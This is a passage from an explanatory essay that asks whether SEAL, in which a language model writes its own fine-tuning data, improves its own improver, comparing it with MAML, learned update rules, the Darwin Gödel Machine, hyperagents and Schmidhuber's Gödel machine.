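Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$ the difficulty of the example and $(w - w^*)\cdot g$ its usefulness. In the worked example, the squared distance starts at 4, the difficulty term adds 4, and the usefulness term subtracts 8, leaving 0. Both quantities depend on the student's current weights, so an example that helps the student now may do little for it later. SEAL has to score new self-edits in every round for the same reason.

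The most capable teacher Liu and colleagues consider is "omniscient", meaning it has access to the student's weights, loss and algorithm. It can construct inputs along the line from the current weights to the desired ones, as we did above. They prove that, for a broad class of loss functions, the number of examples this teacher needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In some cases one example is enough, if the teacher is allowed to use large enough inputs.

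### What SEAL's writer cannot see or control

The formula for $y$ contains $w$, so the teacher needs the student's weights to compute it. Suppose we believe the weights are $(1, 0)$ and supply the same example, but the second weight is really 3. The model predicts 6, its error is only $-4$, and the second weight moves by 0.8 instead of 2. If the second weight is really 6, the model predicts 12, and training on our example lowers that weight by 0.4, which is the wrong direction.

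SEAL's writer is in a similar position, since it is given the passage but not the weights. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), a follow-up to the work on omniscient teachers, describes an omniscient teacher as one that "knows almost everything about the learner". It treats its own method, for a teacher with less information, as a step towards teaching a learner whose workings are hidden. SEAL's writer and learner are the same network, so the weights do affect what the writer produces, but that is very different from reading them and calculating a target.

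A writer might get around this through practice. If its training rewards texts that work on a particular learner, it could learn to write for that learner without seeing the learner's weights. The best evidence comes from *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026). They trained a version of Llama 3.2 to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, and an older model, GPT-2, then trained on the paraphrases in the ordinary way. The reward depended on whether the pattern of increases and decreases in a 21 by 21 patch of weights in GPT-2's output layer matched a chosen QR code. After reinforcement learning, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases reproduced the code in its weights.

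This result is striking because GPT-2 learned by a standard procedure and only the text was special. But the model writing the text had a much more informative reward than SEAL's. For each paraphrase, Thrush and colleagues calculated how much the result would improve if that paraphrase counted slightly more in GPT-2's training, which requires tracing the effect back through the training steps. SEAL instead uses the updated model's performance directly as the reward. They consider that approach intractable for their tasks because it gives one score for a whole training run.

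The details of the calculation also mattered. In a related test, where the target was a small picture of the number 67 made from 42 weights, only one setup drew it perfectly, and only on a second attempt with different articles. That setup traced the effect through 96 training steps and used Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. GPT-2 also returned to the same starting weights each time, so the writer could adapt to a fixed learner, whereas SEAL's learner changes after every round. The QR code fixes only the direction of change in 441 of the tens of millions of weights in that layer. Ordinary-looking text can evidently steer weights with surprising precision, but controlling 441 of them is far from choosing a whole update.

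SEAL's data also has to be text. In the linear model, $x$ can be any list of numbers, so a teacher can adjust it by any amount. SEAL's writer has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, and there may be no sentence that produces quite the right change. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) avoids this restriction by directly optimising embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model normally converts text into before processing it. Its method optimises them using gradients from a frozen copy of the model, then fine-tunes the model on the result with LoRA.

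The last difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the sentence that would produce a given change in a large language model. The model's output is not a simple weighted sum, one sentence affects millions of weights at once, and fine-tuning takes many steps, each of which depends on those before it. LoRA also limits the possible changes. In the passage experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, so the total change to each weight matrix has to be a sum of 32 simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so most conceivable changes don't have this form, and no self-edit could produce them.

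The linear model is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that better data can never amount to a better learning procedure. The derivation can't show how close SEAL's writer comes to choosing its own updates.

### A better starting point

A learner can also get better at learning without any change to the data or the update rule. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs their product $ab$, and has to learn to output some number $y$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - y)^2$ and the step size is 0.1. Two copies of the model start with $b = 0$, but one has $a = 1$ and the other has $a = 3$. Both output 0, so testing their answers can't distinguish them.

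One step of gradient descent adds $0.1 \times a \times y$ to $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged, because $b$ is 0. The new output is $0.1 \times a^2 \times y$, which is 10% of the target $y$ for the first copy and 90% for the second, whatever the target is. Both copies output 0 before the step, so the second copy's only advantage is that its weights respond better to training.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a way to find such starting weights, known as MAML. Training runs over many small tasks, such as learning to recognise a new kind of object from a few pictures. For each task, the program takes one or a few gradient steps from the current starting weights, using a handful of examples. It then tests the adapted model on other examples from the same task, and adjusts the starting weights so that the adapted models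 would have done better. With one step of size $\alpha$, and with $\mathcal{L}_i$ as the loss on task $i$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

The expression inside the large brackets is plain gradient descent, and MAML never changes it. Finn and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that learned the update rule itself, and describe theirs as training a model "to be easy to fine-tune". At the time, MAML gave the best results on two benchmarks for classifying images from a few examples, and it also sped up later reinforcement learning.

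MAML succeeds in training models to learn faster, but it doesn't change the update rule. If the improver is defined as the update rule, then MAML doesn't improve the improver, which is a problem for that definition. One can keep the definition, but then a system can get better at improving while its improver stays the same.

Keeping gradient descent fixed does not, in principle, limit what such a learner can become. Finn and Levine (2017) show in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that a deep network with suitable weights, combined with standard gradient descent, can approximate any learning algorithm. In their experiments, learners of this kind also handled a wider range of new tasks than recurrent networks that read in the training examples and output the answers or new weights directly. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that a given training method will find them.

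SEAL's outer loop changes the learner's starting weights, since the writer and the learner are one model, but it doesn't optimize them for later learning. MAML calculates how the starting weights affect performance after adaptation, which Finn and colleagues describe as taking a gradient through a gradient. SEAL's training leaves this effect out because it treats the reward as a constant. If SEAL's learner becomes easier to teach, that is a side effect of learning to write better self-edits. This could well happen, because a model that has practised writing short factual statements might absorb them more easily, but the practice could also make it harder to teach in other formats.

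The version of SEAL with a separate student could settle this. If the student always started from the same weights, any remaining gain would have to come from better text. The difference between that gain and ordinary SEAL's gain would show how much the starting point contributes.

### Why reserve the word "recursive"?

Someone could accept all of this and still refuse to call SEAL recursive because the network's architecture and basic learning algorithm stay the same. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's narrow use of the word applies here too. In a comment on the post "...Recursion, Magic", which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Hanson asked, "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?" He argued that each new thing people learn to change creates new possibilities for improving everything else.

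SEAL is a small but clear example of what Hanson describes, because it lets training improve how the model chooses to restate an article.

Hanson had described such loops more broadly earlier in the month. In his account, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second, and these relations can form a cycle where A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. By this standard SEAL contains a very short cycle, since the writer produces self-edits and is then trained on the best of them. Yudkowsky once used the idea almost as broadly. His list of factors that let one competitor pull ahead of the others included "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes "a resource input or a variant structure". Training data seems to count as a resource input. But this was a passing comment, not a definition, and in later posts he put much more weight on changes to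 the thinker's own algorithms.

The strongest part of the affirmative case concerns the level at which the training acts. The outer loop trains the model to turn new material into changes in its own weights, and this skill carries over to passages the loop never used. In Yudkowsky's scheme the skill is at least metaknowledge, the level of scientific method, because it concerns how to learn rather than facts about the Amazon. It is less clear whether it also reaches the cognitive level. The linear model and MAML both show that a system can gain the effect of a new learning algorithm without anyone replacing gradient descent, but neither shows that SEAL has done so.

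Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that what counts is improvement that can be reinvested in further improvement, rather than the level reached. He agreed that programmers use programming languages to write better programming languages, but noted that some of them still swear by Emacs, an old text editor, and asked whether computer science would be so far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He suspected that any delay would come mostly from fewer people using computers, and so from less investment, rather than from programmers being less able to do computer science.

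His question suggests measuring reinvestment by removing an improvement and seeing how much later progress slows. For SEAL, one could run the second round twice on the same 50 passages, once with self-edits from the writer trained in the first round and once with self-edits from the original model. Training the same model on each set of winning self-edits would show how much the first round's gain contributes to the second. The procedure feeds the gain back, because the trained writer supplies the next round's candidates. But a writer could become much better at helping a model learn about Wikipedia passages and still contribute little to finding the next improvement in its own writing.

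Using "recursive" in a broad sense also gives no reason to expect the gains to last. Hanson, who argued for the broad sense, thought that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the rate of economic growth.

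## The case that it only improves the inputs to a fixed improver

Every figure in SEAL's results table could be correct even if training a model to write its own training data doesn't improve the improver. On this view, the improver is the procedure that updates the weights using text and decides which texts to reward. People designed this procedure, and it works the same way in every round, while reinforcement learning only supplies it with better text.

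### What a self-edit cannot change

A self-edit's effect on a model depends on many things its writer did not choose. The table lists the main ones, with the settings Zweiger and colleagues report.

| Part | One passage at a time | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Next-word prediction on all the text | Next-word prediction; the model chooses whether all the text counts or only the answers |
| Rule for changing the weights | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
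| Adapters | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 |
| Learning rate and passes through the data | 0.001 and ten passes | The model chooses both |
| Instruction to the writer | One fixed prompt | One fixed form to fill in |
| Outer loop | ReST^EM | ReST^EM |
| Reward | For the best of five self-edits | For every self-edit that leads to a correct solution within 375 training steps |
| Test | Questions by SQuAD's crowdworkers, graded by GPT-4.1 | The puzzle's known solution |

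In the passage experiment, the writer controls nothing in the table. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of training passes for every passage. A short passage full of dates might need fewer passes than a long argument, but the writer cannot change the number.

The instruction given to the model that writes the training data makes a large difference. In a later version of their paper, the MIT group also gave the model a passage with no instruction, which they described as letting it decide its own format. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 13.8% for this test, taken from the group's published result files. That is less than half of what the model scores with no training on the passage. The version of Qwen in this experiment had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so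 a more capable model might do better without guidance. But in SEAL as the group built it, much of the skill in choosing what to write comes from a one-sentence instruction that a person wrote.

The puzzle experiment is an exception to some of this, and a supporter of the affirmative case could build on it. One step of the inner update has the form

$$w' = w - \eta \sum_i m_i\,\nabla \ell_i(w)$$

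where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th piece of text, $m_i$ is 1 if that piece counts and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the passage experiment, people set everything in this formula except the text. In the puzzle experiment, the model sets $\eta$, chooses between two patterns for the $m_i$, and decides how many times training goes through the data. These settings belong to the update operator, so here the model does adjust its own update.

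A critic can reply that the menu is small, with 32 combinations of choices about the added examples and the loss, plus two numbers. It seems a more serious objection that the model's choices apply only to copies that the program discards after the test. The researchers set the learning rate (0.00005) and the number of passes (eight) that the outer loop uses to train the model kept for the next round, so during SEAL's training the model never influences the settings of the updates that last.

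Cheong and colleagues state the negative view most clearly, though they don't offer it as a criticism. They define a self-edit more broadly than the MIT group does, as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself, including, in principle, arbitrary code. SEAL and their own variant of it restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which feed a fixed update operator. Under that restriction, they write, improvement comes "not from inventing new learning algorithms" but from finding better ways to generate data and better settings.

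They also distinguish between two tasks that are easy to confuse. Training a copy on statements about the Amazon is meant to make it better at answering questions about the Amazon, not at absorbing the next passage. In Yudkowsky's scheme, each inner update therefore acts at the level of knowledge, so if anything in SEAL improves the process of learning, it has to be the outer loop.

Some entries in the table are fixed only because the MIT group chose to fix them. In Cheong and colleagues' variant, the model writes the instruction itself and picks six settings, including the rank of the adapters. Its best instruction came close to the best human one but didn't beat it. It couldn't change the loss, gradient descent, the reward or the questions. Even an update rule doesn't have to be fixed. Cheong and colleagues cite other researchers who searched over update rules for reinforcement learning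 and found some that outperform the hand-designed ones. SEAL doesn't attempt such a search.

### Constant adaptation algorithms

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky claimed that human brains had stayed roughly constant while science advanced. A commenter named Pearson objected that brains change all the time. People grow new cells in the hippocampus throughout life, and people born blind who learn Braille come to devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant "brains with constant adaptation-algorithms", such as an algorithm for rewiring through reinforcement, not brains with unchanging networks of synapses.

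Applying this reply to SEAL is an inference, but a short one:

1. A network's weights play roughly the role of a brain's synapses.
2. New synapses don't stop a brain from being constant in Yudkowsky's sense, so new weights shouldn't stop a model from being constant either.
3. A change in the procedure that alters the weights would count. SEAL has two such procedures, fine-tuning in the inner update and ReST^EM in the outer loop.
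4. The outer loop never changes. Fine-tuning doesn't change either, apart from the few settings that the model picks in the puzzle experiment.

SEAL therefore seems to leave the improver constant. Yudkowsky's example, an algorithm that rewires the brain through reinforcement, nearly describes SEAL's outer loop.

The third step is the doubtful one. The writer decides which text the update operator receives, and in a simple enough model, whoever chooses the data can choose the update. A supporter could therefore count the writer as part of SEAL's adaptation algorithm, in which case training does change the algorithm. But the scientific method also changes how people take in new information. It has improved human learning far more than lists of implications have improved Qwen's, and Yudkowsky still counts scientists' brains as constant. To use his criterion, a supporter needs a reason for including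 the writer that doesn't also apply to the scientific method.

Yudkowsky himself suggests a possible reason. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he remarks that the first person to invent Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not thereby become a Bayesian. People can discover a better way to think and still be unable to rewrite themselves to follow it. SEAL's outer loop does write the new habit into the model's weights, so the trained model produces longer and more specific lists in response to the same prompt. This is different from knowing a rule and failing to apply it, but less different from a person practising something until it becomes automatic, which Yudkowsky would presumably also count as new synapses under an old algorithm.

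The same post compares brains with natural selection. Each new adaptation in a gene pool makes others possible, so evolution builds on its own results, but the process of selection stays the same. Yudkowsky describes a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". In SEAL, the trained writer would correspond to the gene pool, and the outer loop to natural selection.

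Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, one of which helps the affirmative side. He says that sexual recombination, itself a product of evolution, changed how evolution works. Recombination changed how new variants arise but not how they are selected, and one could say the same about training SEAL's writer. A critic would answer that recombination introduced a new method of producing variants, whereas SEAL's program uses the same method in every round, giving the current model the same prompt and sampling its output. On this view, training changes only the distribution that the program samples from. This answer seems right for SEAL's passage experiment, but it is less convincing for the variant by Cheong and colleagues, in which training also changes the instruction that produces the self-edits.

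An older term for this kind of arrangement is "weakly self-improving process". *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a message on the SL4 mailing list, quotes a definition in which an "externally constant process" acts on a pool of accumulated complexity. The examples are evolution acting on hominid genes and human brains acting on cultural knowledge. *Re: Seed AI milestones*, another message on the list, describes such processes simply as "learning processes". Human culture is also weakly self-improving, so classifying SEAL this way doesn't show how large or lasting its gains will be.

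### Every system rests on something fixed

Every program runs on hardware, and even one that redesigned its hardware would still have to obey the laws of physics. If a fixed part were enough to disqualify a system, no system could improve its own improver, and the negative case would apply to every system as much as to SEAL.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that an AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code would still have a protected level "of a sort", first the machine code and later physics, but that this level "would not contain the dynamic of optimization". On this test, a fixed part counts against a system only if it does some of the optimising. Gradient descent and ReST^EM would count against SEAL because they determine how the weights change and which self-edits are kept, but its graphics processors would not, because they carry out whatever calculation they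 receive.

This test can't be the whole answer. A fixed optimiser might be good enough that it never holds the system back, and Finn and Levine's theorem suggests that gradient descent could be, given suitable starting weights. Conversely, hardware that is too slow could hold a system back without doing any optimising. A better test is whether the fixed part limits further progress. Yudkowsky seems to have had a similar idea in mind when he discussed the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself. He thought some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might "hamper the system with a protected level".

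The LessWrong wiki's entry on *recursive self improvement* argues that human brains are a limit in this sense. If people never learned to modify their brains, new discoveries would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could acquire. But people have not reached this limit, if it exists, after thousands of years of progress, so a fixed part can limit progress eventually without having any effect for a very long time.

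One can test whether a fixed part is holding SEAL back now by changing it by hand and seeing whether the trained system does better. The MIT group's experiments allow a rough version of this test for some parts.

The adapters don't seem to be a limit in the passage experiment. Zweiger and colleagues tried rank 64, which allows a wider range of changes to the weights, but settled on rank 32. The prompt is clearly a limit, because the rewriting prompt led to higher accuracy even after reinforcement learning, and the model writing the data had no way to switch to it.

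SEAL's training also requires questions with reference answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this "prevents RL training of SEAL from scaling to unlabeled corpora", meaning text that comes without such questions. Getting better at writing training data doesn't give the model more of these questions. As a remedy, they suggest letting the model write its own questions while the passage is still in view.

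Having the model write the questions would give the outer loop as many as it needs, but someone would still have to make sure they were good. In the SEAL paper, Zweiger and colleagues criticise methods in which a model supplies its own reward as "fundamentally limited by the model's current evaluation abilities". The same criticism could apply to model-written questions, though less strongly, since the model could check its answers against the passage. If the questions were poor, the model would learn to write training data that helps its copies do well on a poor test. If they were good, the model would have taken over one of the most important human contributions to SEAL, which would weaken the case that SEAL only improves the inputs to a fixed improver.

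The evidence about the update operator is mixed. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another and kept the changes, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. They suggest penalising such losses in the reward, which would leave the writer to find texts that do less damage, or restricting the weight changes so that they interfere less with what the model already knows. People would have to make either change, because SEAL can't alter its own reward or update operator. Still, if penalising the losses worked well, it would show that a better writer can overcome a weakness in plain fine-tuning.

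People who call SEAL's learning algorithm fixed usually mean gradient descent, but the evidence that gradient descent limits SEAL is weaker than the evidence that the prompt and the questions do. The prompt is also the easiest part to put under the model's control. The case that SEAL only improves the inputs to a fixed improver is strongest for the questions and the reward, because they determine what counts as an improvement.

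### Better notes, same brain

Zweiger and colleagues compare SEAL to a student making her own notes, and add that some people condense what they hear into a diagram while others prefer text or mathematics. This analogy makes it harder to argue that SEAL only improves the inputs to a fixed improver, because a student who learns to take better notes has improved at learning, even though she has the same brain as before.

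A critic could answer that this description is accurate and not an insult. Note-taking and remembering are separate abilities, and one can improve without the other. If the student attends a lecture without taking notes and remembers no more of it than she would have a year ago, her memory hasn't improved. One could run the same test on SEAL by fine-tuning both the reinforcement-trained model and the original model on bare passages and checking whether the reinforcement-trained one does better. Zweiger and colleagues don't report this comparison.

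Another test is to train Qwen on data written by a different model. GPT-4.1 had no training in how Qwen learns, yet in the single-passage test its data worked almost as well as data from the Qwen model that SEAL had trained to write it. This suggests that most of the data's value comes from qualities that would help many models learn, which fits the critic's view that SEAL improves the data rather than the learner. A supporter would say the comparison misses the point, because a model that can write data as good as GPT-4.1's no longer needs GPT-4.1. The supporter counts the way a model writes its own training data as part of the learner, and cares about how much the model learns from a passage without outside help.

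A real student also decides how long to study, notices which notes aren't helping, and goes back to the lecture to fill the gaps. SEAL's writer can't do any of these things. It produces its text in one attempt and doesn't see how the copy performed. Cheong and colleagues' prompt brings the model a little closer to the student. In it, they describe the instruction for creating data as "analogous to note-taking" and ask the model to plan the training of a copy of itself, including the number of passes. Human-written questions don't count against the analogy, since students don't usually set their own exams.

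Both sides can agree that the student has become better at learning, and that good habits might help her more than a slightly better memory would. They disagree about whether this makes her better at finding still better habits. Notes from a course on how people learn might help her do that, but notes about the Amazon probably won't. SEAL has no way for what a copy learns to change how the writer works. If a passage described an excellent study method, the outer loop would train the writer to produce good notes about the method, not to use the method.

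## The case that it is a matter of degree

A third answer is that SEAL improves its improver to some extent, more than a system that only practises a task and less than one that can rewrite the code that modifies it. Every system that learns has some parts it can change and some it can't, so on this view it matters less than it seems to whether the writer counts as part of the improver.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to stating this view. They built a program that can edit its own procedure for making edits. They accept that every system anyone builds has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and claim only that theirs "moves this boundary substantially outward". They also argue that adding a system to improve the improver doesn't get rid of the fixed part, because that system would itself be fixed and would need another to improve it,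 and so on without end.

### Changing what the model learns from

The simplest self-training systems learn from their own successful answers. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues gave a language model questions with known answers and had it write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the model on it. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that would lead there, and kept that reasoning too if it reached the answer. The improved model then tried the questions again. The model's skill at answering changes, while the questions, the rule for keeping reasoning and the fine-tuning procedure stay the same.

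Even STaR has some feedback, since a model that reasons better also writes better reasoning to train on. SEAL's outer loop works in much the same way, but it filters texts by how well a copy of the model does after training on them. A list of true but unhelpful statements about the Amazon could pass a test of correctness but score lower in SEAL than a more useful list.

SEAL lets the model control the training text only in the passage experiment, and settings such as the learning rate only in the puzzle experiment. It isn't obvious which experiment gives the model more control.

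Cheong and colleagues combine the two kinds of control. Before seeing any passage, their model writes a plan that contains the instruction for making training text and the settings. It then reads each passage and follows its own instruction. In each round the model proposes five plans and tries each one three times on each of 50 passages. The outer loop trains the model to produce the plans that worked best and the texts that came from them, so training affects both which method the model chooses and how well it carries that method out.

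Some plans were unusual, including one that asked for a metaphor for every sentence, such as photosynthesis as a factory that produces energy. More freedom also gave the model more ways to go wrong. In one version of the experiment, two of the first five plans set the learning rate so high that training badly damaged the copies. That version showed the model its best and worst earlier plans, and Cheong and colleagues think this helped it recover in the next round.

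### Changing the learning rule

People designed the loss in all these systems. *Disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind project that learns the loss instead. This is the work on learned update rules that Cheong and colleagues cite.

A reinforcement-learning agent normally follows equations that researchers wrote, which turn its predictions and rewards into a loss. In this project a neural network called the meta-network computes the loss. It begins with random weights, so at first it amounts to a random learning rule. A large population of agents learns with this rule, each in its own environment. The program estimates how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network so that agents using it would perform better. If an agent has weights $\theta$, the meta-network has weights $\phi$, and the agent takes only one learning step, a simplified version is

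$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta} L_{\phi}(\theta), \qquad \phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla_{\phi} J(\theta')$$

where $L_{\phi}$ is the learned loss, $J$ measures the agent's performance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. MAML also looks at performance after learning, but it uses that information to find better starting weights $\theta$. Here the same kind of calculation changes the rule by which $\theta$ moves.

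Oh and colleagues first trained a rule, called Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it to train agents in two other collections of environments. They also trained a second version on all three collections and tested both rules on further games, including NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the learned rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, and that training on a larger and more varied set of environments produced better rules.

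This project alters an update operator much more directly than SEAL does. But the agents that benefit from the better rule use it to play games, not to design learning rules. The procedure for adjusting the meta-network stays the same throughout, and the rule stops changing when the search ends. A system can therefore change its learning rule and still have little of the feedback that Yudkowsky had in mind.

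AI developers also have models work on training code directly. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, reports results from a task in which the company's Claude models rewrite training code to make it run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with an earlier model to about 52 times with a later one. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models, and they describe performance on a test task, so they don't mean that the company now trains its models 52 times faster.

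Rewriting training code is a direct change to the training procedure, and nothing in SEAL's passage experiment comes close to it. However, a program that runs faster and produces the same weights hasn't changed how the model learns from each example. It resembles Yudkowsky's optimising compiler, which becomes faster without making different decisions. Speed could still matter if researchers use the saved time to try more ideas. How much it matters depends on the fraction $f$ of the research cycle that they spend waiting for that code. If the code becomes $s$ times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

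$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

As with Engelbart's word processor, a large gain on one part of the work can be a modest gain for the whole. If waiting takes up half the cycle, a 3-fold speed-up of the code makes the cycle 1.5 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it about 1.96 times as fast. No further speed-up of the code could make the cycle twice as fast.

### Changing the program around the model

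*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The system changes this program's code but no model weights, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. That agent analyses logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

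On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source software, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages and is less likely to appear in the models' training data, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Practical changes to the agents included a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing a piece of text, where the original tool handled only whole files. The agents also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

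Modifying a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should be better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. They compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved in the early rounds and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is more direct evidence of a better improver than anything in SEAL's results, because the comparison varies only which agent makes the changes. The improvements also carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the frozen model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

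*ThetaEvolve* (2025) builds on AlphaEvolve, in which a frozen language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better solutions to open mathematical problems. ThetaEvolve keeps a large database of programs and also trains the model that proposes changes, using reinforcement learning while the model works on the problem. A fairly small open model in this system found new best-known bounds on two problems, one of them about packing circles.

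The trained model also made faster progress than the untrained one on problems it had not trained on. This is evidence of an improved improver, since the model's job is to improve programs and training made it better at doing so in general. But as Cheong and colleagues point out, ThetaEvolve always applies the same strategy, reinforcement learning after each batch of attempts. The model cannot replace that strategy with a better one.

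In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt that asks an agent to look at its failures and propose a change. The prompt is specific to coding, and no agent can edit it. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that outside coding, getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code. Their hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both parts. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. Over many rounds, hyperagents added a tracker for scores and a memory for lessons. In one saved note, a hyperagent recorded that an early version was too harsh in reviewing papers and that a later version was better balanced, and suggested combining them.

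To test whether the meta agent had improved, Zhang and colleagues froze it, gave it a task agent $A$, and let it produce up to $k$ new agents. If $S$ is the score on test problems, their measure is

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A)$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the new agent that does best on separate validation problems. This measures the improver by what it can do for something else. The hyperagents had developed on two tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. The test was a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, with $k = 50$.

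Starting from the original task agent, the original meta agent produced a median improvement of 0.0 over five runs, and the evolved meta agent produced 0.62. The original meta agent produced only 0.10 when it started from the evolved task agent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from changes to the meta agent, the part that makes the changes to the task agent.

The original task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the 0.62 may come from fixing the format rather than from grading well. The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with the earlier improvements reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements clearly helped early on, but the experiment doesn't establish that they led to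 a better final result.

Hyperagents still have a good deal that they can't change. In the main experiments this includes the language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the rule that picks which agent to modify next. That rule gives agent $i$, with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working offspring, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the top three scores. If that average is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.6 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.73, while one that scores 0.7 and has three offspring gets 0.22. The rule favours good agents that the system has not yet tried to improve many times. It takes no account of how good an agent's offspring are, except that good offspring have high weights of their own.

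The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems with different designs. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while running, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) arranges this research by how much of the improvement machinery a system can edit, and calls Gödel Agent and hyperagents "fully open-ended systems". That label is too strong for hyperagents, given the parts that Zhang and colleagues held fixed.

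### The Gödel machine

These systems are named after a theoretical design that can change far more of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

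$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program})$$

When the machine finds such a pair, it switches to the new program. The new program may replace the proof searcher as well as the problem solver, so a rewrite can change how the machine looks for later rewrites.

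The condition is stricter than it looks because a machine that keeps its current program goes on searching and might find an even better rewrite later. The value of that possibility is part of $u$ on the right-hand side of the inequality, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the utility function and the initial search strategy.

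This guarantee requires the machine to forgo any improvement it can't prove. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and some of these may concern useful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory will miss many more. Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A tool for running tests may not help a coding agent, even though it sounds useful, because its effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody knows how to prove that effect in advance. Their system tests changes on a benchmark instead of looking for a proof.

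Even the Gödel machine can't alter the rules by which its hardware operates, and any rewrite has to be better according to its existing utility function. But it can change much more of itself than SEAL can. In the comments on "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky agreed that Schmidhuber was describing "a genuine recursion from object-level to metacognitive level", of the sort he meant. He added that the problem was, "to put it mildly", harder than Schmidhuber seemed to think.

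### One scale or several?

The table compares these systems. If improving the improver were a single quantity, we should be able to rank them by it.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What selects the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Weights: how the model reasons | Questions, filter, fine-tuning | Whether the answer is right |
| SEAL, passages | Weights: what training text the model writes | Instruction, settings, fine-tuning, outer loop | A copy's test score after training |
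| SEAL, puzzles | Weights: which settings the model picks | List of options, gradient descent, outer loop | Whether a copy solves the puzzle |
| Self-written plans | Weights: which instructions, settings and text the model writes | Loss, gradient descent, outer loop | A copy's test score after training |
| Learned update rules | The loss that agents learn from | Method of adjusting the meta-network, environments | Agents' performance after learning |
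| Anthropic's speed-up task | Code that trains a model | The task and its goal | Speed of the new code |
| ThetaEvolve | Weights of the proposing model; its programs | Reinforcement-learning strategy | Quality of the solutions |
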